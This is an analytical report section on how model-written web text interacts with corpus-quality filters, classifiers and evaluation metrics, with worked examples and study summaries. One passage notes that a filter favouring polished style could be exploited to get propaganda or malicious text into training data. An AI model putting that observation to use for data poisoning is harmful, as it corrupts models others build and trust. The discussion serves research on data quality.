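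### How CCNet ranks web pages

Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory released CCNet in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They wanted large, clean collections of text in many languages, and used Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

Their program first removes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70 percent of the text in a crawl. A classifier then identifies each page's language, and the program discards the page if the classifier's confidence is 0.5 or lower.

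The next step uses a 5-gram model, which extends the bigram model by predicting each token from the previous four. Wenzek and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages, using Kneser–Ney smoothing to give some probability to sequences that never occur in the training text. The program uses these models to compute the perplexity of the web text, and a low value means that the text resembles Wikipedia.

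Finally, the program ranks each language's pages by perplexity and divides them into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail. Each language has its own cut-offs because raw scores are not comparable across languages. The English model, for instance, was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one, and Wenzek and colleagues think such differences affect the scores more than page quality does.

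News and other well-written prose tended to fall in the low-perplexity head, while lists of keywords had high perplexities. Some good writing also scored high, such as chatty blog comments and posts on specialist forums with their own jargon. Wenzek and colleagues therefore kept all three bands and let users choose among them.

They tested whether the ranking was useful by training word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, on each band. In English, embeddings from the head got 77.9 percent of word analogies right, compared with 74.2 percent for the middle and 62.0 percent for the tail. The order was the same in Polish. These tests used a crawl from February 2019, when there was little synthetic text that the filter could misclassify as good writing.

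### Where synthetic pages would land

Because the bands are equal thirds, a page's place depends on its competitors. If predictable synthetic pages enter the crawl and a developer recalculates the cut-offs, some human pages will drop from the head to the middle without having changed. Suppose that 33 percent of English pages are synthetic, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026. The contamination of the head then depends on how many of the synthetic pages land there:

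| Share of synthetic pages that land in the head | Synthetic share of the head |
|---|---|
| One third (the filter makes no difference) | 33% |
| Half | 49% |
| Two thirds | 66% |
| All | 98% |

There is little evidence on which row is realistic. The clearest measurements come from the Binoculars experiments, where Hans and colleagues also tested perplexity on its own. On collections of stories, news and student essays, they found that when a ChatGPT text was randomly paired with a human one, the ChatGPT text had the lower perplexity under Falcon at least 99% of the time. A filter that scored pages this way and kept the most predictable third would fall near the bottom of the table.

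CCNet, however, scores pages with a 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four tokens and so can't capture how predictable a whole paragraph is from its topic. The score also measures likeness to Wikipedia, and a chatbot's cheerful advice might not look much like an encyclopaedia. Thompson and colleagues' finding that mass-translated text had low perplexity has a similar limitation, since they used GPT-2.

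In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 through a filtering pipeline, along with comments that language models wrote about the same videos. They joined short comments into longer documents, then removed duplicates, unreadable text and documents with unusual perplexity under GPT-2. Human comments survived best, along with those from a mix of models that each wrote about a particular theme. Comments from a single model survived less well.

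Tripto and colleagues' filter worked differently from CCNet's, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the idea that perplexity filters favour synthetic text. They discarded documents whose perplexity was more than two standard deviations from the average in either direction, so very predictable text could be removed too. Their retention figures also combine the effects of several filters, including one that removes documents with nearly the same meaning, which a single model's repetitive comments are more likely to fail. The themed comments were also shorter, with a target of 40 words instead of 200.

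Other recent filters also reject both extremes of perplexity. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version in which developers train a small model on the corpus and discard the documents whose perplexity is furthest from the median. Such a filter has no separate human reference. It keeps what is typical of the corpus, which depends increasingly on synthetic pages as more of them enter a crawl.

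Seo and colleagues demonstrated this effect with Chinese text. Their filter replaces perplexity with a measure that takes less compute and is based only on how common each token is in the corpus. When they added Chinese text equal to 1 percent of an English corpus, the filter marked nearly all of it as noise. Once the Chinese portion passed about 20 percent, the filter began to keep it. Synthetic English would probably not stand out even at 1 percent, because it uses the same common words as human English. Still, the experiment suggests that this type of filter can't be relied on to remove a kind of text that already makes up a quarter of the crawl.

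One-sided filters that keep predictable pages may favour the newest models' output less than that of older models. Binoculars detects synthetic text when it is more predictable than its context would suggest, and these filters favour synthetic text for a related reason. If the output of GPT-6 Sol is no longer unusually predictable, it may have lost some of its advantage in the filter too. But a Binoculars score of 0.97 is a ratio, and a text can have a human-like ratio and still have low perplexity, as "Blowin' in the Wind" does.

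### Synthetic text in Wikipedia

CCNet uses Wikipedia as its human reference, and people can paste model output into Wikipedia articles. The models that Wenzek and colleagues released in 2019 don't have this problem because they were trained on articles that predate ChatGPT, but they are outdated. Retraining them on today's Wikipedia would add current topics and vocabulary, along with an unknown amount of synthetic text.

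Visokay and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Brooks and colleagues that ran two detectors, Binoculars and GPTZero, on new English Wikipedia articles. Brooks and colleagues set both detectors to flag 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5, and reported a lower bound on the synthetic share of the new ones. Using old Wikipedia articles as the reference may have made the estimate more cautious than they intended. Language models commonly train on Wikipedia, so old articles may score as partly memorised text. A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them could also miss synthetic articles that no model has memorised.

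New articles are also only a small part of the encyclopaedia, so little can be inferred about the whole from their synthetic share. Visokay and colleagues' survey does not give a separate figure for Wikipedia, because it includes Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, only in the average for the most central domains.

A small amount of contamination would probably do little harm to the filter. Suppose that people follow "plays a" with "crucial" 2 percent of the time and models do so 20 percent of the time, and that 5 percent of Wikipedia's text is synthetic. If both use "plays a" equally often, the probability of "crucial" in the combined text is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 2.9 percent. This increase would lower the perplexity of a page that contains the phrase once in every 100 tokens by about 0.4 percent. The drop would be larger for pages full of such phrases, but most of them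 would stay in the same band. For a filter like CCNet's, synthetic pages among the candidates are therefore a more serious problem than synthetic text in the reference, unless Wikipedia contains far more of it than this example assumes.

### Do search engines favour predictable text?

Search rankings are another way to test whether software built on language models favours text that such models generate. Studies cited in *DeGenTWeb* found that synthetic text outranked human text in question answering and web search. One found that neural retrievers, which use language models to compare queries with documents, favoured synthetic text, while another found that term-based retrievers, which match words, did not.

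If synthetic documents ranked well only because they repeated more of the query's words, term-based retrievers should have favoured them too. They did not, so something in the way language models represent text seems to give synthetic documents an advantage. Low perplexity is a plausible explanation, because the models inside neural retrievers first learned to predict text. But when a model rewrites a document, it may also make the structure tidier or the answer more explicit, which could also raise its rank. To isolate the effect of perplexity, researchers would have to vary it while keeping a document's meaning and organisation the same, then check whether the document's rank changed.

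DeGenTWeb's own data from a working search engine show no such advantage. Between February and August 2025, the developers sent Bing 10,000 queries, each the title of an article from the how-to site wikiHow, and collected the top 20 results. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6 percent were mostly synthetic. At least one of these appeared in the top ten for 44 percent of queries. The mostly synthetic sites had a median rank of 12, slightly worse than the other sites' median of 11.

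The developers conclude that Bing does not significantly demote synthetic sites. But the data include only pages that had already reached the top 20, so they can't rule out a penalty or a bonus. If Bing had pushed many synthetic pages out of the top 20, or lifted many into it, the average ranks within the top 20 could still look much the same. The comparison also doesn't control for page quality, as an experiment with matched documents would.

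## Quality classifiers that learned from model output

CCNet's perplexity filter scores web pages by how closely their text resembles Wikipedia. Many developers now use quality classifiers instead, which are small models that score pages to select those that enter a training corpus. Some of the best-known classifiers were trained on language model output. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to predict the scores a language model gave to a sample of pages. DCLM's was trained on examples of good text, about half of which seem to be model-written. Models trained on the selected pages do well in tests. But if these classifiers favour model-like writing, a filtered corpus could contain a larger share of synthetic text than the web it came from.

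### Llama's scores and FineWeb-Edu

In 2024, the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb, an English training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl crawls, the latest from April 2024. Its developers removed duplicates and badly formed pages, then wanted a smaller corpus of educational pages. Meta had used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3's training data but had not released them, so Hugging Face built a public classifier.

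According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as 460,000 and includes the prompt. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also carries advertising. Later points depend partly on the writing. The page must be coherent for the third point, have a "clear and consistent writing style" for the fourth, and be easy to follow for the fifth. The developers aimed the prompt at school material so that Llama would not favour research abstracts and other highly technical pages.

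Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have been very expensive, so the developers trained a small one to predict Llama's scores. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear formula converts the list into a score. The developers trained only the formula, using 410,000 of the scored pages, and tested it on the other 50,000.

The developers round the classifier's score and keep pages with 3 or more. On the test pages, the classifier's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama also scored at least 3 with the share of pages Llama scored at least 3 that the classifier kept. If those two shares are equal, Llama would have rejected 18 percent of the kept pages. Because the developers treated Llama's scores as the truth, this test can't reveal a consistent mistake by Llama,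 such as scoring text in its own style too highly.

The threshold of 3 removed 92 percent of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, which became FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues then trained two small models on equal amounts of text, one from each dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (37 percent against 33), and on ARC, a set of school science questions (57 percent against 46).

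The pages that Llama scored came from a crawl in early 2024. About a tenth of English pages were synthetic by then, according to an interpolation from Visokay and colleagues' estimates. The sample may therefore have included tens of thousands of model-written pages, none of them marked as synthetic.

### Chatbot answers as examples of good text

DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) is a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of filter, including a perplexity filter like CCNet's, and got the best results from a simple classifier that uses only a page's words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages labelled as bad, scored every page in their collection with it, and kept the top 10 percent.

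Of the good examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses for training chatbots. The other 100,000 came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues paired each question with its top-scoring answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes OpenHermes 2.5 as a synthetic dataset. If models wrote all of it and people wrote all the Reddit posts, half of the good examples are synthetic. The synthetic share of words could be higher or lower, since the two kinds of example may differ in length. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the good examples as generated by language models, which leaves out the Reddit half.

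The bad examples were a random sample of web pages that had passed basic cleaning, and Seo and colleagues point out that such pages contain a substantial amount of well-formed text. In effect, the classifier learned to separate chatbot answers and popular Reddit explanations from ordinary, mostly human-written web text. This is close to what a supervised detector does, except that the classifier gives better scores to text resembling model output.

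An invented example shows how this could favour a model's phrasing. Suppose that "delve into" occurs in 2 percent of the OpenHermes examples, but in only 0.1 percent of the Reddit posts and web pages. It would appear in 2,100 good examples and 200 bad ones. Based on this phrase alone, a page that contains it is about ten times as likely to be good as bad. A page written by a person would get the same increase in its score for containing the phrase.

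Li and colleagues compared their choice of good examples with more conventional ones, using models of 7 billion parameters. Core is an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100:

| Source of good examples | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 (a web-page collection) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
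| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The partly synthetic examples gave the best results on both measures, although all the MMLU scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The result doesn't show that model authorship helped, because these were also the only examples in the form of questions or instructions with answers, and people wrote many of them. Comparing a classifier trained only on human answers with one trained on model answers to the same questions could separate the effects of authorship and format.

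DCLM's corpus should contain very little synthetic text, because Li and colleagues used only crawls from before 2023. Their classifier selected from pages nearly all written by people, and it kept the tenth that most resembled its good examples. On a crawl from 2026, it would be selecting from synthetic pages as well.

Other developers have built on this approach. *GneissWeb* (2025), another training corpus, uses both DCLM's classifier and its own, which was trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated highly. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier whose good examples include OpenHermes 2.5 and textbook-style passages written by language models. Its developers train it in rounds, using the pages that one version selects or rejects as examples for the next. If the first version favoured synthetic pages, later versions would be trained on more of them labelled as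 good and might favour them more strongly. It is unclear whether this has happened.

### Rewriting 100,000 pages in Wikipedia's style

To test whether presentation alone can change a classifier's decision, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open language model, rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with two similar ones from Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chip company Nvidia:

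| Classifier | Mean score of originals | Mean score of rewrites | Pages that rose from 2 or less to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted pages into 26 subject areas and scored 20,000 from each with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The rewritten pages had a higher average score in every area.

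So the same information can pass or fail depending on how a page presents it. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Llama's prompt gives points for coherence and clear writing, and a page may become more useful for teaching when a model removes its clutter. The classifiers also read at most 512 tokens, so a shorter rewrite could move material within that limit that came later in the original. The rewriting model may also sometimes have changed the content despite its instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewrites must contain some errors and describe their figures as approximate.

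The experiment didn't include pages rewritten by people, so it can't separate the effect of Wikipedia's style from the effect of a model's wording. A human editor might have raised a rambling blog post's score just as much by rewriting it as an encyclopaedia entry. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary synthetic pages, most of which don't imitate Wikipedia and many of which don't start from a human page. For example, a chatbot's cheerful product description could score lower than the average human page.

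Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then checked whether the problem came from the labels. They had master's students rate 100 documents by the same scoring rules, with three students per document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the model that supplied FineWeb-Edu's labels. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on typical pages.

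The gap would give synthetic text an unfair advantage only if Llama overrated model-written pages more than human ones, and the results don't include separate gaps for the two. If Llama overrated every page by the same amount, a threshold of 3 would correspond to about 2.2 on the students' scale.

Li and colleagues found that a model's judgements of quality can follow people's fairly well. They had 16 AI students and professors judge whether 499 pages would be good for training a language model, then tested a filter in which a language model makes the same judgement directly. Given one page that people considered good and one that they considered bad, the filter scored the good page higher about 82 percent of the time. This figure measures only the order of the scores, so a model can rank pages roughly as people do and still score them all too generously. The judges rated usefulness for training,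 not educational value, and the pages came from before 2023, so the result doesn't show how the filter would treat synthetic text.

### How a small preference changes a corpus

Even a modest difference in pass rates can noticeably change what a filtered corpus contains. As a hypothetical, suppose that 25 percent of pages are synthetic, and that a filter passes 12 percent of synthetic pages and 8 percent of human ones. Of 10,000 pages, 300 synthetic and 600 human ones get through, so the filtered corpus is 33 percent synthetic. In general,

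filtered share = ps / (ps + (1 − p)h)

where p is the prevalence before filtering, s is the pass rate for synthetic pages and h is the pass rate for human pages. Only the ratio of s to h matters. A filter that passes 60 percent of synthetic pages and 40 percent of human ones would produce the same mixture as the one in the example. The table shows the result for a prevalence of 10 percent, roughly the level for English pages in early 2024, for the hypothetical 25 percent, and for the 33 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages in August 2026:

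| Synthetic pass rate relative to human | 10% before filtering | 25% before filtering | 33% before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| The same | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| 1.5 times | 14% | 33% | 42% |
| Twice | 18% | 40% | 50% |
| Three times | 25% | 50% | 60% |

The Wikipedia-style experiment suggests how large the ratio could be for one kind of page. FineWeb-Edu kept 8 percent of its source text. If 8 percent of the experiment's original pages also passed, and rewriting pushed few of them below the threshold, then adding the 6 percent that rewriting lifted above it gives the rewrites a pass rate of about 14 percent. This is 1.75 times the rate for the originals. At that ratio, filtering would raise the prevalence of synthetic text from 25 percent to 37 percent.

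For the web as a whole, the ratio could be much lower because the filter also selects by subject. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has more pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and fewer about business, entertainment, travel and real estate. Much of the growth in synthetic text has been on obscure sites, many of them owned by small businesses. The filter would probably reject a model-written page about a roofing firm's services because of its subject, even if it were well written.

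The effects of style and subject can even point in opposite directions. Suppose that the web consists only of explanatory articles and business pages, with these invented pass rates:

| Kind of page | Human pages that pass | Synthetic pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory articles | 30% | 45% |
| Business pages | 2% | 3% |

Synthetic pages pass 1.5 times as often as human pages in both categories. But if explanatory articles make up a quarter of human pages and only a tenth of synthetic pages, 9.0 percent of human pages pass overall, compared with 7.2 percent of synthetic pages. Filtering would then reduce a synthetic share of 25 percent to 21 percent, despite the classifier's bias toward model style. If explanatory articles made up 40 percent of synthetic pages instead, the synthetic share after filtering would rise to 42 percent. Many synthetic pages are advice articles meant to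 attract search traffic, so the higher figure is not absurd.

### What developers have found in their data

No one seems to have published a measurement of the synthetic share of FineWeb-Edu, or of a recent crawl filtered by DCLM's classifier. The evidence from developers is less direct and mostly concerns text before this kind of filtering.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives one example. The company trained the base model behind R1, its reasoning model, on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data. Its researchers noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and they say the base model may have picked up knowledge from other models this way. They still describe the data as "naturally occurring", meaning that the company collected the text from the web rather than generating it. That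 doesn't guarantee that people wrote it. The paper confirms that there was contamination but doesn't give the share of pages affected.

Hugging Face looked for the same thing by counting seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". Their combined frequency stayed about the same until the crawl from spring 2023, then rose steeply. The developers stress that people use these phrases too, and that much of ChatGPT's output contains none of them. The count therefore shows when synthetic text began to spread, but not what share of the text is synthetic or whether the educational filter later removed the pages containing these phrases.

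It would be fairly easy to test directly how filtering changes the share of model-written text. FineWeb labels every page with its crawl, so a researcher could run a detector on pages from the same crawl before and after filtering. To allow for detector error, they could measure the false-positive rate separately on pre-2022 pages that passed the filter and those that failed. Hugging Face has also published Llama's original scores. Comparing the scores of flagged and unflagged pages on the same subjects would help show whether Llama rates model-written text more highly.

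### 192 small models and no evident harm

Synthetic text in a training corpus might not matter to a developer if the resulting models are just as good. Hugging Face has some evidence on this. While testing filters, its developers noticed that some crawls produced better models than others. For each of FineWeb's 96 crawls, they trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on different random samples of 27 billion tokens, then averaged the test results. This took more than 60,000 hours of processor time.

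The most recent crawls performed strongly, which led the developers to count phrases common in ChatGPT's output. They concluded that synthetic text "does not seem to drastically harm" the newest data and might even improve it.

This is good evidence against severe damage at the levels of synthetic text present in early 2024. It is weaker evidence about small effects, because crawls also differed widely for reasons the developers could not explain, and an improvement in something else, such as the mix of sites, could hide a modest loss. The synthetic share of English pages has also roughly tripled since April 2024, and Hugging Face warns that the finding may not hold for much larger training runs. The developers used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which would not necessarily show whether the models' writing had become less varied. Repeated training on model output, where each generation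 learns from the last, is a different situation.

### When developers rewrite the web on purpose

Some developers now deliberately add model-written text to their corpora. The Nemotron-CC, BeyondWeb and FinePhrase teams all had language models rewrite web pages for training and found that this improved the resulting models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, rewriting models and source pages. It describes the aim of rewriting as preserving a page's information while improving its presentation.

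These results are a serious objection to treating a classifier's preference for model style as a defect. If a clear rewrite is better training material than the messy original, a classifier should score it higher. The changed decisions in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment might then be improvements, at least where the original page contained something worth learning.

The argument applies less well to synthetic pages found in a crawl. A developer who rewrites pages can choose the originals, check the rewrites against them and decide how much unaltered web text to mix in. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects, including Nemotron-CC, rewrote only pages that had already been filtered. A synthetic page in a crawl may have been generated from a one-line prompt, with no source for its facts. If good presentation raises its score, the classifier may keep it even though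 it is wrong or nearly empty. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that someone could exploit this weakness to get propaganda or malicious text into training data.

Li and colleagues' experiments show why developers judge a filter by the models trained on the pages it selects rather than by whether people like those pages. The filter that agreed best with their human judges led to worse models than DCLM's word-pair classifier did, with a Core score of about 28.5. Several versions of the classifier scored over 31, though they agreed with the judges only about 73 percent of the time. Human approval was a poor guide to how useful a page was for training, and human authorship may be a poor guide too.

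But a corpus that is useful for training can be a poor sample of how people write. Penedo and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted other kinds of text:

| Text | Perplexity after training on FineWeb | Perplexity after training on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
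| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

The educational filter made academic prose more predictable and everyday writing less so. It would have had much the same effect on a crawl containing only human writing, because it selects textbook-like pages whether a person or a model wrote them.

A developer who needs a human reference therefore can't rely on a corpus's reputation for quality. Keeping only FineWeb-Edu pages crawled before 2022 would remove nearly all the synthetic text, but the rest would still contain too much textbook prose and too little casual writing. People wrote nearly all of DCLM's corpus, but it is similarly skewed because a classifier chose pages that resembled chatbot answers and popular Reddit explanations.

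## Evaluations that compare models with human text

Developers also need human text after training, to measure how closely a model's writing resembles people's. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) proposed a score of the same name, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model's text is closer to a sample of human text. If that sample contains synthetic text, a model can score higher without writing any more like a person.

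### How MAUVE computes its score

MAUVE measures two ways in which a model's text can differ from human text. The model may write things that people wouldn't, such as the same sentence over and over, or it may fail to write things that people would. A model that produced nothing but flawless weather reports would differ only in the second way.

The tester starts with a sample of human texts and a sample of the model's. In the original experiments on web text, GPT-2 wrote 5,000 continuations, each from the first 35 tokens of a passage. An embedding model then turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A clustering algorithm sorts the human and machine texts together into 500 groups. The share of each sample in each group gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the model's.

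MAUVE compares histograms with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P|Q) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/Q(j))

where the sum runs over the groups. The divergence is 0 when the histograms match. It is infinite if some group contains human texts but none of the model's, which happens often. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1. KL(Q|R) captures text that people wouldn't write, and KL(P|R) captures human text that the model fails to produce. Each value of λ gives one point on a graph:

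(exp(−5 KL(Q|R)), exp(−5 KL(P|R)))

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and the score is the area under it. The 5 is a scaling constant that spreads the scores over a readable range.

GPT-2 scored 0.02 on MAUVE when it always chose the most likely next word, which makes it repeat itself, and 0.94 when it used a better method of choosing words. Pillutla and colleagues had 214 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judge which of two continuations was more natural. The workers' ranking of eight versions of GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.95 with MAUVE's ranking.

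### When a quarter of the human sample is synthetic

Suppose that there are only two groups, chatty texts and formal ones. People's texts are 70 percent chatty and the model's are 30 percent chatty. At λ = 1/2 the mixture is half chatty, so

KL(Q|R) = 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) = 0.082

and exp(−5 × 0.082) is 0.66. The other coordinate is also 0.66. Repeating this for every λ gives an area of 0.76.

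Now replace a quarter of the human sample with the model's own texts. The sample becomes 60 percent chatty, and the model's score rises to 0.90. The table adds a rival model whose texts are 90 percent chatty:

| Human sample | Chatty share of sample | Score of the model | Score of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 70% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 25% from the model | 60% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rival's text is closer to what people write, but it ranks second when measured against the contaminated sample. The smallest and largest versions of GPT-2 scored 0.88 and 0.94, so testers may care about differences much smaller than those in this example. The effect could be larger or smaller with 500 groups.

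### Perplexity on recent web text

A perplexity test measures how well a model predicts human text. As Pillutla and colleagues point out, such a test doesn't evaluate any text the model wrote. But it still needs human text, and recently collected web text is partly synthetic.

Because log perplexity is an average over tokens, a mixed test set gives

log perplexity(mixed) = (1 − e) × log perplexity(human) + e × log perplexity(synthetic)

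where e is the synthetic share of tokens. With invented values for two models and e = 0.25, the results are:

| Test text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Synthetic only | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Mixed | 10.1 | 9.4 |

If a tester had measured model A's perplexity at 12.0 on an old, clean sample and 10.1 on a new, mixed one, the drop would look like better prediction of human text. Model B predicts human text slightly worse than model A but scores better on the mixed set, perhaps because it trained on more model output. New names and events in recent text should raise perplexity, which could offset the drop caused by model-written text and make the figure seem stable.

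Removing synthetic pages with a detector would help only if the detector's mistakes were unrelated to how predictable the text is. A test set cleaned with the detector Binoculars would lose some of the most predictable human pages and keep the least predictable synthetic ones.

### The conflict between recent and clean text

Testers could avoid synthetic text by using only writing from before 2022. Tripto and colleagues chose old YouTube comments partly for this reason. They compared more than two million human comments with comments by 35 language models and found that no combination of models matched the diversity of the human comments.

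A model may have memorised old public text, such as the US Constitution, during training. It might then complete a web page word for word from a 35-token opening, and its perplexity and MAUVE scores would partly measure memorisation. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) examines this problem for machine translation. Researchers usually call it data contamination, meaning that the test text has entered the training data, which is different from a contaminated reference.

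For a model trained on the web up to the middle of 2026, no public text is both reliably human and certain to be absent from the training data. Text old enough to be reliably human may have been in the training data, while text published after the cutoff comes from a web where about a third of English pages are synthetic. Unpublished documents from before 2022 would avoid both problems, but they would still be outdated. Tripto and colleagues kept the topics comparable by giving the models information about each old video, but a model that used the slang of 2026 would still look less human than it should.

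### Replacing human translations with a model's

Replacing human references with synthetic ones can also change the results of tests that compare each output with a particular reference answer. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, measured this with Flores, a translation test made of Wikipedia sentences and their translations into many languages. They kept the English sentences but replaced the reference translations in 11 languages with translations by GPT-4o-mini. They scored three translation systems against both the original references and the replacements.

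Most scores rose. In French, the ranking of two systems also changed. The scores are BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Original references | GPT-4o-mini references |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's NLLB | 87.04 | 96.75 |
| Helsinki-NLP | 88.39 | 89.40 |

NLLB gained almost ten BLEU points and Helsinki-NLP only one, although neither system had changed. NLLB's French was apparently closer than Helsinki-NLP's to GPT-4o-mini's. Independent translations of the same sentence rarely score near 90, so Huang and colleagues may have computed BLEU in an unusual way, and the absolute values should be read with some caution.

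They replaced the translations and left the Wikipedia sentences alone, so their result is better evidence of what would happen if hired translators used a model than of what happens when tests are built from Wikipedia articles that models have altered, which is the risk they warn about. It is also an extreme case, since every reference was synthetic. If the scores moved in proportion to the synthetic share, which is only roughly true of BLEU, the two systems would tie once about 16 percent of the references were synthetic. Huang and colleagues estimated from word frequencies that models had affected about 1 percent of Wikipedia text in some categories by early 2025.

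### Crowd workers and ChatGPT in 2023

A tester can pay people to write text instead of collecting it from the web. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West were among the first to check whether paid workers do the writing themselves, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Around June 1, 2023, they offered MTurk workers a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, and collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

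The researchers trained a detector specifically for this task, using summaries that workers had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It classified 21 of the new summaries, or 46 percent, as synthetic, and 15, or 33 percent, at a much stricter threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these estimates span a wider range, from 20 to 61 percent.

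Keystroke records supported the detector, which flagged none of the five workers who had typed their summaries without pasting anything. Pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract. Veselovsky and colleagues deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their figure is not an estimate of chatbot use in crowd work generally.

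### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies found very different rates, depending on the platform and on what they counted:

| Study | What it counts | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents who seem to have used a model for written answers | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed a test for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents identified as AI agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
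| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions completed with ChatGPT's help | 1% | Not studied |

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) report running the same short survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academic researchers, in the summer of 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted using a model. The share flagged on Prolific is based on only 50 people. They flagged nobody in another group of 50, whom they had asked not to use AI.

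Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for agents, programs that complete a survey on their own. They first gave the tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed. On Prolific, 6 percent failed. If the tests detected every agent, correcting for false positives would put the share of agents on Prolific at about 4 percent, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

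In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms and found hardly any agents outside MTurk. Even on MTurk, the responses they flagged looked more like the work of older bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon works for Prolific, and the study used Prolific's own authenticity check. Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific makes this conflict of interest less worrying.

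The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers by time with 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0 percent of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over that period. Yet 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once. This helps explain why surveys of workers can give alarming figures even when few answers are affected. Zulkey (2024), for example, reports that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions.

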